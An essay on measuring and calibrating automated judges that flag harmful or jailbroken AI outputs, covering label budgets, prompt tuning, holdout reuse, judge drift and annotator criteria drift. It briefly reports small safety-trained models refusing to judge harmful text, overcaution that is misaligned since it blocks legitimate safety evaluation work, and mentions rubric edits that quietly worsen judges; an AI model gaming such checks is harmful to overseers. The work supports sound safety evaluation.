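In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (June 2026), Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models given written instructions. All four judged the same 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each of which three people had labelled. The published figures are enough to recover the counts.

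| Labels from | Responses labelled harmful | Attack success rate | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 45% | | |
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 53% | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% | 89% | 6% |

The classifier flagged too many responses, and the prompted models missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. Multiplying the classifier's flag rate by its precision lowers it from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. The same correction lowers Qwen2.5-7B's rate of 8%, which was already far too low. Gao recommends the correction but says it doesn't account for harmful responses that a judge misses.

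The tendency to miss harm may not hold for other prompted judges, so the direction of a judge's errors has to be measured for the particular model, prompt and outputs. Gao used small models and didn't tune the prompt, so the wording may explain some of the misses. The responses also came from a set built to validate the HarmBench classifier, which may make that classifier look better. When Mu gave a larger model the judging prompt from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, the model wrongly flagged 30 of the 330 responses and missed harm in 18.

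Results for the HarmBench classifier show how much measured accuracy depends on the sample. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 300 examples, and it wrongly flagged 26.8% of the 190 safe ones. Many of those false flags were among the 100 benign examples taken from another dataset. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) used responses from ten experiments, including four with many questionable automated labels.

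| Sample | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's validation set (Gao) | 90% |
| 400 responses from four models and five attacks (Mu) | 88% |
| Responses from ten experiments (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*) | 82% |
| 300 examples, 190 of them safe (Chao and colleagues) | 78% |
| 100 responses rewritten as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 75% |
| Flagged responses, Gemma 27B, direct requests (Schwinn and colleagues) | 58% |
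| Flagged responses, Llama 3.1 8B, direct requests (Schwinn and colleagues) | 45% |

The samples also differ in their share of harmful responses and their definitions of harm, so the table doesn't measure the effect of any one shift. But a team that read only the first row would have little idea how well the classifier would work on the team's own outputs.

### Dividing the labels

A team should therefore spread its labels over the models, attacks and types of harm it intends to test. If it has 300 labels for four models and five attacks, each of the 20 combinations gets 15 labels. Even if the judge gets all 15 right in one combination, its error rate there could still be as high as about 20% by the rule of three. Dividing each combination by five types of harm leaves three labels per group.

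The team can instead pool the labels, which gives 75 per model and 60 per attack. If the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 7 points for each model and 8 for each attack. Pooling can hide a problem that occurs only when a particular attack is used on a particular model. To measure sensitivity to within 10 points for every combination of model and attack, the team would need 35 harmful responses per combination, or 700 in total. People would also have to label all the safe responses they came across while finding the harmful ones.

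Spreading 300 labels across models and attacks is still better than using them all on one model or attack, because it can reveal large failures. Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful responses to four of the attacks but only 40% for the fifth. If half of the fifth attack's 60 labelled responses are harmful, the judge should catch about 12 of the 30, and the interval would run from 25% to 58%, so the team would know something was wrong. With no labels from the fifth attack, the team would report a sensitivity of 95%.

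An equal split doesn't suit every case. Well-defended models produce few harmful responses. Timm and colleagues found none among 200 labelled responses from two such models, so they couldn't estimate the judge's miss rate on either. Equal groups also don't match real traffic, so a team that uses them has to reweight them before reporting an overall rate.

The team needs to label a fresh sample of outputs when a new model, attack or type of harm arrives, and before it reuses an old calibration set. The sample should include outputs the judge passed as well as those it flagged. A modest number is enough to detect a large change. Suppose the judge's miss rate has been 10% and the team decides to investigate if it misses at least 7 of 30 new harmful outputs. If the miss rate is still 10%, this happens by chance less than 3% of the time. The check has a 94% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, but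 only a 39% chance of detecting a rise to 20%.

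## Using labels to train the judge or tune its prompt

When a team finds that its judge misses harm from a new attack, it can use the labels that exposed the problem to fix the judge. It can fine-tune the judge on them, add some of them to the prompt as examples, or rewrite the rubric to cover the mistakes. The team then needs different labels to test whether the fix worked, because the original ones are now part of the tuning set.

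How much a training example helps depends on whether the judge already handles similar cases, whereas a margin of error depends mainly on the number of examples. A large model may need only a few examples to learn the boundary between what a policy allows and what it prohibits, while a small one may need thousands.

### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared both uses of labels on the same data. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses to 440 unsafe instructions, marking each response as fulfilling or refusing the request. Half the responses answered the original instructions and half answered altered versions, such as translations. The labelling took about 50 hours in total, or 25 seconds per label. The researchers used 2,640 labels for training and kept 4,400 for testing. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge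 and the human labels.

| Judge | Instructions only | Six examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on 2,640 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.796 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.534 | 0.607 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.715 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.390 | 0.006 | 0.808 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.539 | 0.136 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.544 | −0.545 | 0.812 |

Fine-tuning brought models with 7 or 8 billion parameters up to the level of GPT-4o, but still below the researchers' average agreement with each other, which was 0.905 on 100 shared responses. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, nearly all of the gain was in sensitivity, the share of fulfilled requests that it detected, which rose from 54% to 89%. The share of refusals that it recognised rose only from 94% to 95%.

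Examples in the prompt helped the larger models a little and made the small ones much worse. Xie and colleagues attribute abnormally low scores to the models' safety training, which led them to refuse to judge harmful text. The researchers counted these refusals as disagreement. Versions of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B without that training scored 0.639 and 0.714 with examples in the prompt.

For each instruction, the prompted judge's prompt contained six labelled responses to that same instruction. Prompting therefore took 2,640 labels to cover the benchmark, as many as fine-tuning.

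The training and test sets also shared all 440 instructions, and each fine-tuned judge was trained on six labelled responses to every one. The scores therefore show how well a judge handles new responses to instructions it was trained on. That is enough for *SORRY-Bench*, which always uses the same instructions, but the judge could do worse on others. Testing this would have required keeping some instructions out of training entirely. *SORRY-Bench* also reports only one training size, so the results can't show whether 500 labels would have been enough.

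### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

When a model already represents the difference between safe and unsafe content internally, training can take very few labels. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) uses the internal representations of vision-language models, which take both images and text, to help them recognise dangerous requests. The researchers varied the number of training samples and measured the attack success rate on the VLGuard benchmark:

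| Model | No training | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 93.4% | 26.0% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 61.9% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.4% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The first five samples account for most of the improvement in every row. On another benchmark, MM-Safety, LLaVA's attack success rate rose slightly with more samples, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Extra samples also reduced the loss of general ability. Qwen-VL's score on MM-Vet, which tests that ability, fell from 29.8 to 26.0 with five samples but only to 28.8 with 20.

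Twenty samples were enough to bring LLaVA's failure rate below 5%, but by the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes at least 60 harmful test cases with no failures.

With so few labels, the choice of examples matters a lot. If every unsafe picture in the training set happens to be dark, a classifier can learn to detect darkness. *SafetyPairs* (2025) reduces this risk by pairing each unsafe image with an edited version that changes only what made it unsafe. Small classifiers trained with these pairs did better on new images than those trained on the same kind of data without them, and the researchers expected the benefit to be greatest when labels were scarce. A team could do the same with text by pairing a harmful answer with a copy that leaves out the dangerous details.

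*UniGuard* (2026) gets more from each label by rewriting labelled cases as single prompts, responses, conversations and records of AI agents at work. The study chose 1,000 cases, both clear and difficult, from four public safety datasets and used the rewritten versions to fine-tune Qwen3Guard, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard was already a safety classifier, so the result also depends on the labels used in its earlier training. A team starting from a general-purpose model of the same size would probably need more labelled cases.

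The best-known claim about small training sets comes from Google Research, which in August 2025 described a way to train models to recognise unsafe advertisements. The process finds examples that the model has trouble classifying, has experts label them, retrains the model and repeats. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) reports that five or six rounds took about 250 to 450 expert labels and replaced about 100,000 crowd-worker labels. A model with 3.25 billion parameters then agreed with experts 55% to 65% more than before.

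That is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how often the model was right. The figures work out to a 220-fold to 400-fold reduction in labels, while the 10,000-fold reduction in the title is for production systems. Google changed both the annotators and the way examples were selected. joejoe1313 credits the selection, but even with randomly chosen examples, a model trained on experts' labels would probably agree with experts more than one trained on crowd workers' labels. Separating the two effects would take a third model, trained on a few hundred expert labels for randomly chosen advertisements.

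Labels chosen this way are also a poor basis for measurement. thenote.app's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* describes a process in which each round's expert labels are used for both evaluation and fine-tuning, so the scores may be a weak indicator of performance on ordinary advertisements.

Some teams will not collect even a few hundred labels for a new failure. *LiSA* (2026) argues that retraining is poorly suited to deployed systems when failures are rare and the only feedback is an occasional user report. It instead leaves the safety classifier unchanged and turns the reports into reusable rules.

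### Rewriting the rubric

Labels can also shape a judge through its written criteria. An early automated method is AutoCalibrate, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, built for judges of text quality:

1. Experts score a set of examples, which the researchers call the golden set.
2. A language model sees a few of these examples with their scores and infers the criteria behind them. It repeats this with many random selections, which produces a varied pool of drafts.
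3. The judge scores the golden set with each draft, and the method keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts'.
4. For each of those drafts, the model sees examples on which the judge and the experts strongly disagreed. It corrects the criteria, adds detail or rephrases them.
5. The judge scores the golden set again, and the criteria with the highest correlation win.

AutoCalibrate's written criteria raised the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, and from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval. Part of this gain may come from having any criteria at all, because the uncalibrated prompt had none.

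AutoCalibrate needs no access to a model's parameters, and people can read and correct the criteria it produces. But it uses the same golden set to draft the criteria, choose among them, find their mistakes and select the final version. The final version's correlation on that set is therefore a tuning result and is partly due to chance.

A better rubric can't help if the judge lacks the information it needs. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) used software test results as labels to rewrite the prompt of a judge that assesses code written by an AI agent. When the judge saw only the code change and its description, the rewritten prompt caught 5 of 13 faulty changes in the validation set. Twelve of the 13 looked correct, and only hidden tests revealed the fault. Two teams of engineers reviewed 25 similar failures with the same limited information; one team missed 23 and the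 other missed 22. In a case like this, developers should give the judge more context instead of collecting more labels.

### Choosing a prompt on the examples that measure it

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts for a judge, tests each on the same 50 labelled examples and keeps the best. All 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 85%. Each score will still differ from 85% by chance, and the developer will pick the luckiest. If the prompts make their errors independently, the average winning score is approximately:

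best score = p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of examples, k is the number of prompts, and c is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 prompts, c is 1.87. With 50 examples, the square root is 5 percentage points, so the best-scoring prompt scores about 94% on average. With 500 examples, it scores about 88%.

| Prompts compared | Average winning score, 50 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
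|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 91% | 88% | 87% |
| 20 | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% | 89% |

The developer in this example would report a nine-point improvement when nothing had improved. When some prompts are better than others, choosing the highest-scoring one tends to help, but its score still overstates its accuracy on average. A small set also often leads to the wrong choice. If one prompt is 85% accurate and another is 90% accurate, the worse one would be chosen about 22% of the time with 50 examples and about 1% of the time with 500.

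Choosing the best-scoring prompt inflates measured sensitivity even more when harmful examples are scarce. If 20 prompts each catch 90% of harmful outputs and make independent errors, at least one will almost certainly catch all the harmful outputs in a set that has only ten.

In practice, prompts that differ by a sentence and run on the same model tend to get the same examples wrong. Their scores therefore rise and fall together, and picking the highest one overstates accuracy by less than it would if their errors were independent. If the correlation between the prompts' errors is r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the highest-scoring of 20 prompts on 50 examples scores about 90% instead of 94%.

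Editing a prompt by hand is the same kind of selection, even if the developer only ever has one prompt. Suppose the judge gets 8 of 50 examples wrong. The developer reads the mistakes, adds a sentence to the prompt for each, and keeps only the sentences that raise the score. If this fixes five mistakes, measured accuracy rises from 84% to 94%. The score would be the same whether the new sentences express general rules that also work on new outputs or fit only the examples that prompted them, and some may do each.

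The formula can't correct for this, because nobody knows how many versions the developer considered and rejected. The excess can also be larger than for 20 prompts written in advance, since each edit targets a known error. In the extreme case, a prompt that listed the answers to all 50 examples would score 100% on them.

### Keeping a valid measurement

The simplest remedy is to use the test set only once, after all tuning has ended. The usual intervals then apply. If the developer reads the judge's mistakes on the test set and revises the prompt, that set becomes part of the tuning set and the team needs a new test set.

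Shahidi and colleagues followed this procedure for another judge, which predicts whether engineers will accept an agent's code changes. Their labels recorded whether engineers had accepted or abandoned each change. They used 125 changes to rewrite the prompt, 27 to choose among the rewrites and 17 for a final test. On the final test, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.16 to 0.51. When a team has few labels, splitting them this way gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the gain. Here the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.74, which barely rules out no improvement.

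Cross-validation wastes fewer labels. A team with 100 labels divides them into five parts, runs the tuning procedure on four parts and scores the resulting prompt on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has served as the test, then averages the five scores. In the example with 20 equal prompts, the average would be about 85%, as it should be. Each run must repeat every step that uses labels, including the choice of the best prompt. Software can do that, but a person who has read the mistakes in one part can't forget them when that part becomes the test. Each run may also produce a different prompt, so the average measures the tuning procedure rather than the final prompt.

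Developers who tune by hand can instead label a fresh batch in every round. The new batch gives an unbiased score for the current prompt and then joins the tuning set. Five rounds of 50 labels require 250 labels, and each score still has a margin of about 10 points. Picking the round with the highest score reintroduces selection error. If all five prompts were equally good, the highest of their scores would average 91%, as in the table.

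A more elaborate remedy is to limit what the developer learns from the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents two algorithms that let an analyst reuse a test set (or "holdout") many times.

The first, Thresholdout, compares a prompt's score on the tuning set with its score on the holdout. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the developer receives the holdout score with random noise added. Otherwise, the developer learns only that the scores are close. A developer who isn't overfitting therefore learns very little about the holdout and can keep using it.

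The other algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy on the holdout is at least 85%. Ten answers can come in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences. If these answers are all the developer learns from the holdout, at most 1,024 final prompts are possible, and the evaluator can choose a margin wide enough to cover them all. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any sample size, gives this margin at 95% confidence:

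margin = √(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n)

M is the number of possible final prompts and n is the number of examples in the holdout. With 500 examples, the margin is 6.1 points for a prompt fixed in advance and 10.3 points after ten yes-or-no answers. If the developer stops at the first "no" or after ten answers, whichever comes first, only 11 sequences of answers are possible and the margin is 7.8 points. With 50 examples and ten answers without this stopping rule, the margin is 33 points, which is too wide to be useful.

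Thresholdout also needs more data than most safety teams have. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. But the guarantees are weak for a small holdout. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an error bound for Thresholdout that is never smaller than the threshold divided by the square root of the accepted chance of failure. With a threshold of 4 points and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is at least about 18 points, however large the holdout. Actual errors would usually be smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

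Both algorithms fail if the developer reads the holdout examples directly. The guarantee for Thresholdout also assumes that the holdout is an independent random sample of the outputs the judge will label, so it doesn't cover a new attack. With a few hundred labels, a test set used once is simpler and gives a smaller margin of error.

### Recalibrating the judge repeatedly

A judge that passed its test can still get worse later. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift as a loss of agreement between an unchanged judge and the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. The cause may be new user behaviour, a new mix of cases or a new policy. (People's own idea of what is harmful can shift too.)

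*PromptOps* is a system that monitors a judge's errors and rewrites its prompt when needed. Kleinkop and colleagues tried five procedures for the rewriting, alone and in combination:

- GEPA has a language model read records of the judge's work and propose new prompts. It keeps several, including prompts that do well only on some of the examples.
- SIMBA adds a rule or an example at each step and tests the result on small batches.
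- Rubric Synthesis changes only the rubric. A stronger model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the old one, and the best of these and the current prompt on a shared batch wins.
- Simulated annealing changes only the examples in the prompt, adding, removing or swapping one at a time. It sometimes accepts a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck.
- A tree-structured Parzen estimator also chooses examples, but uses the results of earlier trials to predict which sets will do well.

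The researchers tested them on streams of 500 conversation turns from FairBotBench, a set of German and English shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The system updated the prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns, using only earlier turns. Each prompt's errors on later turns are therefore a fair measure of its performance, as they would be with fresh labels in every round.

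Kleinkop and colleagues simulated drift by abruptly changing the mix of scores after turn 214. The table shows how much four of the set-ups reduced the judge's average error on streams where low scores came first, compared with never changing the prompt.

| Judge and procedure | Before the change | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
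| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then Parzen estimator | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, Parzen estimator | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

Rubric Synthesis gave one of the largest gains before the change, but immediately afterwards its prompt did worse than the original. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the prompt had become too specialised to the earlier turns, though they did not test this directly. In all three types of stream, every set-up ended with a lower error than the original prompt, but most did not regain the advantage they had before the change.

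No procedure was best for both judges. Only two of the 23 set-ups, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, offered a good trade-off between error and cost for both. Each set-up was run only three times, so part of any top set-up's advantage may be luck, and the researchers therefore treat the comparison as a screening exercise.

Recalibration can use a lot of computation. A medium-sized version of SIMBA used about 18.7 million tokens on the Gemma judge, or about 37,000 per turn in the stream. A larger version used 26.3 million and did no better.

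Rubric Synthesis had a lower overall error when the system responded to errors faster. Updating the prompt as soon as the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4 points gave an overall error of 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. Waiting until the average over 50 turns reached 0.6 gave 0.56. The quicker setting required more updates.

The experiment gave the system an immediate, noise-free human score for every turn. A team that could label every turn this way would hardly need a judge. If people labelled only one turn in 20, it would take 400 turns to collect the 20 scores that the fastest setting used. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback would be sparse, late and sometimes disputed.

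Recalibration can also introduce new mistakes while fixing old ones. Shahidi and colleagues' revised prompt did better on recent code changes, but on 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.50 to −0.02. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rubric edit can preserve a judge's agreement with people on a benchmark while systematically worsening its verdicts on other data. A team that still receives older kinds of output therefore needs test labels for both old and new kinds.

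## Criteria that change while people label

Labelling can change a person's criteria, which is called criteria drift. This is a problem for all the tuning methods above, because they treat the human labels as a fixed target. Suppose a person labels 60 outputs against a rule that forbids "actionable instructions", and their idea of "actionable" changes as they work. The early and late labels then follow different rules, so even a judge that applies one of those rules perfectly will disagree with some of the labels.

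Labels can also conflict for other reasons, which need different remedies:

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | The person corrects the label after rereading the rule | Fix the label |
| Disagreement between annotators | Two people differ, and each gives the same answer again later | Adjudicate, or keep both labels |
| Change in the outputs | New batches have a different harm rate, but old outputs keep their labels | Label a fresh sample |
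| Criteria drift | One person labels the same output differently and prefers the new label | Rewrite the rule and relabel earlier examples |

A vague rule can cause disagreement and drift. Incomplete guidelines lead people to interpret a concept differently, and screening out poor workers doesn't solve this (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, *Revolt*, 2017). New staff or a new labelling procedure can also shift labels, a change that *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls annotation drift.

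### The EvalGen study

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift while watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. The developer then grades outputs as good or bad while EvalGen generates several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a judge. EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match the developer's grades.

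All nine participants had built products with language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, and participants had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks for its answers. (One of them changed the task to sentiment analysis.)

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but in EvalGen they could only do so by restarting the process. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed to meet this requirement, both wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Grading some outputs before choosing any criteria didn't prevent drift, since one of the two participants who did this was among the five.

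People's criteria can change as they grade and also differ from one another's, as happened with a rule against hashtags. After grading several outputs, one participant decided that the model should not extract "Nike" at all if the tweet contained "#Nike". Another accepted "Nike" as long as the model dropped the symbol. Both got the same check, which searched for the symbol and so matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

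One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Consistent labels can therefore hide a change in the person's criteria.

The study shows that drift happens, but not how much it would change a harm rate. It had few participants, one short session each and no safety task. Shankar and colleagues counted the people who changed their criteria, not the grades that changed. Each output also got a single grade covering all the criteria, so someone who relaxed one criterion and added another might have given just as many bad grades. Safety annotators usually work from a policy that someone else wrote, so they have less room to add criteria, but they still have to interpret words like "actionable".

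### Measuring drift with repeated labels

Ten years earlier, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues had described much the same thing in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) and called it "concept evolution". Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times (Amershi, 2016, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*).

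Random error alone could produce that figure, because a person who gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong would agree with themselves on 82% of examples. But random errors should change about as many labels from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". With 37 changes out of 200, a split of 25 to 12 or more uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Six of the nine experts failed a test of this kind, so their labels had shifted in one direction. The other three may have drifted too, because the test misses people who become stricter in one respect and more lenient in another. Some of the change could also be due to forgetting during the four-week gap.

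Kulesza and colleagues proposed a labelling tool that lets people sort examples into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone who changes their mind about a group can move all of it at once. People revised their labels more often with this tool than with ordinary labelling, and their labels were more consistent. For example, a safety team could keep a group called "general steps only" and move it from harmful to safe if the policy changed.

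An easier check is to put earlier examples back in the queue without telling the annotator. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this in a study where two annotators labelled contrast phrases in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the options. The first annotator kept the original label on 61 of 80 repeats, and the second on 67. The second annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, so the repeats gave no evidence of drift. Yet this annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day.

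The repeats could easily have missed a real shift because so few involved the "annoying" label. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six changed labels to detect a shift, and six are enough only if they all change in the same direction. Repeats chosen at random have the same weakness when harm is rare, since most will be plainly safe outputs whose labels nobody would change. A team should include more borderline cases among the repeats.

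*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* also notes that when examples appear in random order, drift affects comparisons between groups less than it affects absolute rates. Random order helps when comparing models too, because an annotator who labels all of model A's outputs before model B's could make B look safer just by becoming more lenient.

Drift in people's rating standards can also look like an improvement in what they are rating. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers fitted a language-model evaluator to people's ratings of research ideas. AI ideas got higher ratings in a second wave, but the same people also rated a human control idea 0.44 points higher than they had before. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control, the AI ideas no longer showed an improvement. The estimated change was −0.16 points,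 with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real gain remains possible.

### Whether revised criteria are better

People often notice gaps in a policy only when they apply it. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes, then regrade the earlier papers. On this view, drift makes a vague policy precise, and the later labels are better.

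*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people's criteria change as they label. In the study, 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch. The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so a team tracking only the total would have missed that, on average, only 65% of the original labels for a technique remained after relabelling.

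Labels for broad categories changed most. Annotators kept 41% of their "liking" labels, compared with 75% for "door-in-the-face" (making a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable). They often replaced "liking" with a more specific technique, which suggests they had learnt to make finer distinctions.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also did slightly better with the later labels. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, it scored 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones, on a measure of overlap with human labels. But the same annotators produced the human labels used for scoring, between the two passes and after a session that clarified the instructions. The later labels may have matched the scoring labels better because both followed the clarified instructions, whether or not either set was closer to the truth.

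Agreement between annotators is even weaker evidence. It rose from 0.319 to 0.327 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, but the increase was not statistically significant. Agreement improved slightly among experts but not among non-experts. Annotators became significantly more certain of their answers, but that doesn't make the answers more accurate.

The opposing view is that criteria shaped by a set of outputs can no longer measure those outputs independently. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), ten experts, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for answers about nutrition or mathematics teaching from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three model answers. When revising, all three groups based criteria on features explicitly present in the answers.

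Szymanski and colleagues warn that this can overfit the criteria to flawed answers, especially when language models write them. Experts drew on outside knowledge before they saw any answer. One dietitian, for instance, wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. If every answer leaves out the same important warning, a person who derives criteria from the answers may never think to require it. (The procedure asked everyone to refine or add criteria after reading, so the study doesn't show how much they would have changed them unprompted.)

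The proper-noun rule in the EvalGen study is an example of the second problem. Two participants wanted to relax it because the model often failed it, although the failures didn't show that the rule was wrong. If safety annotators relaxed a rule for the same reason, they would judge a model more leniently because it often gave mildly harmful answers.

### A rule narrowed after 60 labels

Suppose a team is labelling 150 outputs in random order. Its policy calls an output harmful if it gives "actionable instructions" for a dangerous act. The annotator labels 30 of the first 60 as harmful, then notices that many of those 30 contain only general steps, such as "gather your materials". The team narrows the rule so that instructions count as actionable only if they supply a quantity, tool or step that the request didn't contain.

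Under the new rule, 12 of the 30 harmful labels are wrong. The annotator labels the other 90 outputs under the new rule and finds 27 harmful. The team then revisits the earlier cases it happens to remember and corrects five of the 12.

| Earlier labels corrected | Outputs labelled harmful | Measured sensitivity of a judge that applies the new rule perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 of 150 (38%) | 79% |
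| 5 of 12 | 52 of 150 (35%) | 87% |
| All 12 | 45 of 150 (30%) | 100% |

With seven old labels left, a perfect judge appears to miss 13% of harmful outputs. A developer who tried to fix those misses would teach the judge to flag answers that the team now considers safe. The order of labelling can also make two equally harmful models look different. If the first 60 outputs had come from model A and the other 90 from model B, the uncorrected labels would give harm rates of 50% for A and 30% for B.

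The case for narrowing the rule is that the old wording left unclear whether general steps counted, so another person could not have reproduced the labels. General steps such as "gather your materials" also don't help anyone cause harm. Narrowing the rule for these reasons is different from relaxing it because the model keeps breaking it.

The objection to the new wording is that it is based on the answers the team happened to see. Suppose a user later describes two methods and the model identifies the one that would work. The answer contains no new quantity, tool or step, so it passes under the narrowed rule, even though it helps the user. If the first 60 outputs included no answers like this, the team had no reason to consider this case.

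The team can test the new rule on fresh outputs, preferably from several models and attacks. People who took no part in the revision label the outputs under both wordings. If the new wording is clearer, they should agree with each other more often when they use it. Agreement alone doesn't show that a rule identifies harm, because people would also agree perfectly under a rule that counted every answer over 500 words as harmful. So a subject expert who hasn't read either wording also decides which answers would help someone carry out the harmful act. The team then checks which wording produces labels closer to the expert's decisions.

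Reading outputs is therefore a good way to write criteria, but the same outputs are a poor test of those criteria. The first 60 outputs are in effect a tuning set for the rule. Their corrected labels can be right, but people will probably agree on these outputs more often than on new ones, because the team wrote the rule with these outputs in mind.

### When a ground-truth set is final

A team can call its labels final once it has met three conditions:

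1. It has frozen the written criteria and given them a version number.
2. People have relabelled all the earlier examples under the frozen criteria.
3. At least two people have independently labelled a fresh batch under those criteria, and their agreement reaches a level that the team set in advance.

When the criteria change, sometimes only some of the labels need rechecking. A narrower rule can only turn harmful labels into safe ones, so the team in the example could recheck just the 30 harmful labels. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026), software relabels the examples that the new definition settles, and people relabel only the ambiguous ones. For a safety policy, many of the affected examples are likely to be ambiguous and would still need human labels.

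These shortcuts assume that the earlier labels followed the earlier rule, which is doubtful if the annotator's criteria were drifting. For small sets, relabelling everything is simpler. Xie and colleagues reported 25 seconds per label for *SORRY-Bench*, and at that rate 60 labels take 25 minutes. The annotators shouldn't see the old labels, because they may repeat them to stay consistent, as one EvalGen participant did.

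Agreement on the fresh batch can be high by luck, especially if the team keeps trying. If two people really agree on 85% of outputs and the team requires 90% agreement on a batch of 50, they have a 22% chance of passing. If the team revises the criteria and tries again after each failure, it has a 63% chance of passing within four rounds, even if none of the revisions helps. The team should therefore limit the number of rounds in advance and report the results of all of them. With batches of 200, the chance of passing in any one round falls to about 3%.

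Annotators should also flag outputs that the criteria don't settle. If a fresh batch of 50 contains none, up to about 6% of outputs could still raise a new question, by the rule of three. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, even with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs people have seen. "Final" can therefore only mean final for one version of the criteria and the kinds of output it covers. If a new attack produces answers that the criteria don't address, the team has to write a new version and meet the three conditions again.

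The two-round validation in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) met some of these conditions. The audit tested whether YouTube videos cited by Gemini 2.5 Pro supported the model's claims. Two annotators first labelled the same 49 claims to see whether they could apply the written criteria consistently. They agreed on 43 (87.8%, Wilson interval 76% to 94%), which the researchers considered good enough for one person to label each remaining claim. The first annotator then labelled another 53 claims, and the second labelled a separate set of 101.

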